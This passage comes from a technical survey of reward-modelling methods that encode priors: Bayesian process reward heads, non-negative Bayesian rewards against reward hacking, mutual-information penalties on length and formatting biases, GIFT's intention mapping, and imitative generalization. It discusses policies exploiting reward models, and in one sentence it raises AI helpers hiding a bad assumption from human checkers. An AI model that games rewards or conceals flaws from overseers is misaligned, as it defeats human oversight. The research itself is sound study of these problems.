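Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, used this method in a model that scores partial solutions to visual reasoning problems by their chance of ending in a correct answer. It has 20 scoring heads on one shared 8-billion-parameter model. Head $m$ gives the score

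$$r_m = \sigma\big(g_m(\mathbf{z}) + \lambda f_m(\mathbf{z})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the shared representation, $g_m$ is trainable, $f_m$ is random and fixed, and $\lambda = 10$. The prior assumes that the reward could be any function that a small random network computes from $\mathbf{z}$. If the shared model represents two partial solutions identically, all 20 heads give them the same score, and the random functions cannot reveal the mistake.

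A separate network estimates how reliable each head is for a given input. The method then multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r_m/0.05}$ to favour low scores. If two equally reliable heads give scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.81. If they give 0.9 and 0.5, the result is almost exactly 0.5, so the method nearly takes the minimum when heads disagree strongly.

On MathVision, a benchmark that Qiao and colleagues treat as out of distribution, the model's calibration error was 21%, compared with 32% for an ordinary model. When the models chose the best of 16 answers, its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary model and 55.4% for an ensemble that weighted its heads equally. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the random functions. Lowering $\lambda$ from 10 to 0.1 reduced accuracy to 55.2%, and raising $\lambda$ to 50 reduced accuracy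 to 56.1%, but the researchers did not report a run with $\lambda = 0$. The model also learned from the success rates of sampled continuations, which, unlike comparisons, give its scores a fixed zero.

### A reward made of a few non-negative features

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, put the prior on features instead of on the network's many weights. Their reward is

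$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly feature $k$ is present in a response and $\Phi_k$ is how much the feature counts for all responses. Both must be non-negative, and both have Gamma priors that favour values near zero. The assumption is that a few features explain any preference and that none of them counts against a response. The model can still penalize rudeness, but only by rewarding its absence.

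The researchers trained ordinary and Bayesian reward models on 40,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, using two language models with 2 billion parameters as base models. The last three rows of the table show test results on other datasets.

| Accuracy on | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, Bayesian | Gemma 2, ordinary | Gemma 2, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 68.8% | 74.2% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
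| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 75.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| *RewardBench* | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 79.7% |

The Bayesian model did better in every row, but its advantage was smaller with the stronger base model. Replacing Gemma with Gemma 2 improved the ordinary reward model about as much as adding the Bayesian structure to Gemma did. The structure also helped more when data were scarce, as a good prior should. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, the Bayesian model matched the *RewardBench* accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 20,000.

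On a test set whose rejected responses are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12 without explicit instruction to ignore length. Duan and colleagues also trained two policies with a larger version of the reward model. Average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for one policy but only from 62.1% to 62.3% for the other. Most of the first policy's gain came from one trivia benchmark.

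The Gamma priors may not account for much of this. The training objective multiplies the terms that pull the model towards them by 0.00001, whereas the standard objective for this kind of approximate Bayesian inference would use 1. The model also beat the baseline even at extreme values of this weight. The requirement that features be non-negative, or the noise that training adds to them, may therefore contribute more than the Gamma priors.

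Nobody chose the features in advance. After training, the researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret the most heavily weighted ones. Seven broad groups of features, including safety refusals and concise problem-solving, reappeared across random seeds, model sizes and datasets. A developer can inspect such a list and object to it only after the reward model has been trained.

### Naming what the score should ignore

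Information-theoretic methods let a designer state one assumption directly: that a named attribute should not affect the reward. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, express this through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, so it also picks up relationships that a linear correlation misses. If $c$ is the model's predicted choice between responses $y$ and $\bar{y}$, and $b$ is the unwanted attribute, the aim is to maximize

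$$I(c;\, x, y, \bar{y}) - \lambda\, I(c;\, b).$$

Neither term is easy to compute. Maximizing a lower bound on the first is the same as minimizing the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, the researchers train a small classifier to predict the attribute from the difference between the two responses' hidden representations. They then train the reward model to make the classifier's predictions uninformative.

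The results varied by attribute. In one experiment, the researchers added a few comparisons that falsely favoured bold text or lists. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold versions 89.0% of the time and list versions 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, these fell to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose on three of the four parts of a filtered *RewardBench* and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth.

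In another experiment, they inserted "Yes, you are right" into 40% of the training responses, more often into chosen responses than rejected ones. When the phrase appeared only in the worse response at test time, accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary model and 88.6% with the penalty. Both experiments test a named attribute whose link to quality changes between training and testing, so they don't show how the reward model handles a bias nobody listed.

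The penalty reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.53 to 0.47. The classifier only had to guess which of the two responses was longer, and that label may be too coarse to remove the preference for longer responses. The ordinary reward model also scored longer responses higher, even though chosen texts in the training data were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens compared with 707). The average difference in length cannot explain that preference, so part of it may come from the base model or from features that accompany length.

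Like the correlation penalty of Ye and colleagues, this one can't distinguish a legitimate effect of length from a spurious one. Lamparth and colleagues found that removing a listed attribute can also shift optimization to an unlisted one.

### Describing the intention in words

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) expresses the assumption as a sentence. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A reward learned from this demonstration might favour paintbrushes, or things that look like paintbrushes, even though the person wanted art supplies. The demonstration fits all three rewards.

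*GIFT* first gives a language model descriptions of the demonstration and of movements that the person did not prefer, and asks what intention explains the difference. The answer might be "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets new objects, the language model decides which are relevant to that intention. It maps each relevant object to a training object with the same role and treats the others as distractors. With $\hat\omega$ for the inferred intention and $f_{\hat\omega}$ for this mapping, the reward of a new sequence of states $\xi'$ is

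$$\tilde{R}(\xi'|\hat\omega) = R\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big).$$

The learned reward $R$ never changes and only has to score situations like those in its training data. Modelling clay earns the same reward as a paintbrush, while a toothbrush earns nothing. If the intention were "set aside painting supplies", the clay would be a distractor too, like the toothbrush. The method thus moves the whole problem of generalization from the reward function to the mapping.

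Amin and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects absent from training, measuring how often the reward identified the better of two movements. Compared with the next-best method, *GIFT* improved this rate by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without giving it the intention. Without the intention, the model often missed relevant objects, so the sentence stating it added information that the model did not supply by itself. *GIFT* also worked on a physical robot arm in two of the tasks.

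The researchers prove that if the reward changes smoothly with dissimilarity, the mapping's error is bounded by how dissimilar the matched states are. In their implementation, however, the language model classifies each object as either equivalent or irrelevant, so a false match counts as perfect similarity and the bound cannot be used to detect it. The experiments also assumed that the robot already had accurate verbal descriptions of the objects, and every task was physical, with a short list of relevant items. Judging an essay or a legal argument would require a much longer statement of what people want.

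### Letting people judge the hypotheses

Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious version in the 2020 essay *Learning the prior*. He observed that ordinary training uses a strange prior, which depends on details of the optimizer and differs from what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data. Beth Barnes called the idea imitative generalization in a 2021 explanation.

A hypothesis $z$ in this scheme is something people can read, such as a long text about how the world works or what makes an answer good. People judge how plausible $z$ is before seeing the data. They also use $z$ to predict the label $y_i$ of each training example $x_i$. A machine-learning system searches for the hypothesis that does best on both counts:

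$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i\,|\,x_i, z)\Big],$$

where $P_H$ stands for probabilities that people assign. This is Bayes' rule with a human prior and a human likelihood, and the network contributes only the search.

In the earlier example, every chosen answer was both correct and confident, so the comparisons could not distinguish a preference for correctness from a preference for confidence. Under this scheme, the choice between them would depend on which one people find more plausible instead of on feature scales or Adam's settings.

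People then use $z^*$ to label a sample of the new inputs, and a network learns to imitate those labels. The network still has an implicit prior, but it now trains on the kind of input it will score. It doesn't have to extrapolate from easy cases to hard ones, because the people using $z^*$ have already done so.

### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is the amount of human labour required. If people spent one minute applying each of 1,000 hypotheses to each of 1,000 comparisons, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours. The proposal is to train models to imitate these judgments, so that people need to make only a small fraction of them. But a search for the highest-rated hypothesis would then favour those that the imitating model overrates, just as best-of-$n$ selection favours overrated responses. People can check the hypotheses the search finds and add their judgments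 to the training data. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, similar updates to a reward model reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

A deeper problem is that a page of text can't contain everything a large network has learned about good code or sound medical advice, and a hypothesis that could match the network might be too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that AI systems could help people judge such a hypothesis by breaking the task into smaller questions or debating the hypothesis's weak points, so that a person would examine only a few parts. The human prior would then depend on those methods working, and on the AI systems not hiding a bad assumption in a part that nobody checks.

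Human priors can also be wrong. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, labellers chose the answer with more jargon slightly more than half the time, which few people would have guessed. Relevant comparisons can correct such a mistake, because the likelihood can outweigh a poor prior. Without relevant comparisons, the result is only as good as the judgment of the people who chose the prior.

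Finally, someone or something has to interpret the statement. In *GIFT*, a language model both writes the intention and applies it, so the model's pretraining determines whether "art supplies" includes a tablet with a stylus. Amin and colleagues warn that language models may infer an intention at the wrong level of abstraction, and their system does not yet abstain when uncertain. But the language model's task is narrow, and people can check its answer. A user who reads "pack paintbrushes" can change it to "pack art supplies" before the robot acts, without knowing which of the reward model's weights to adjust.
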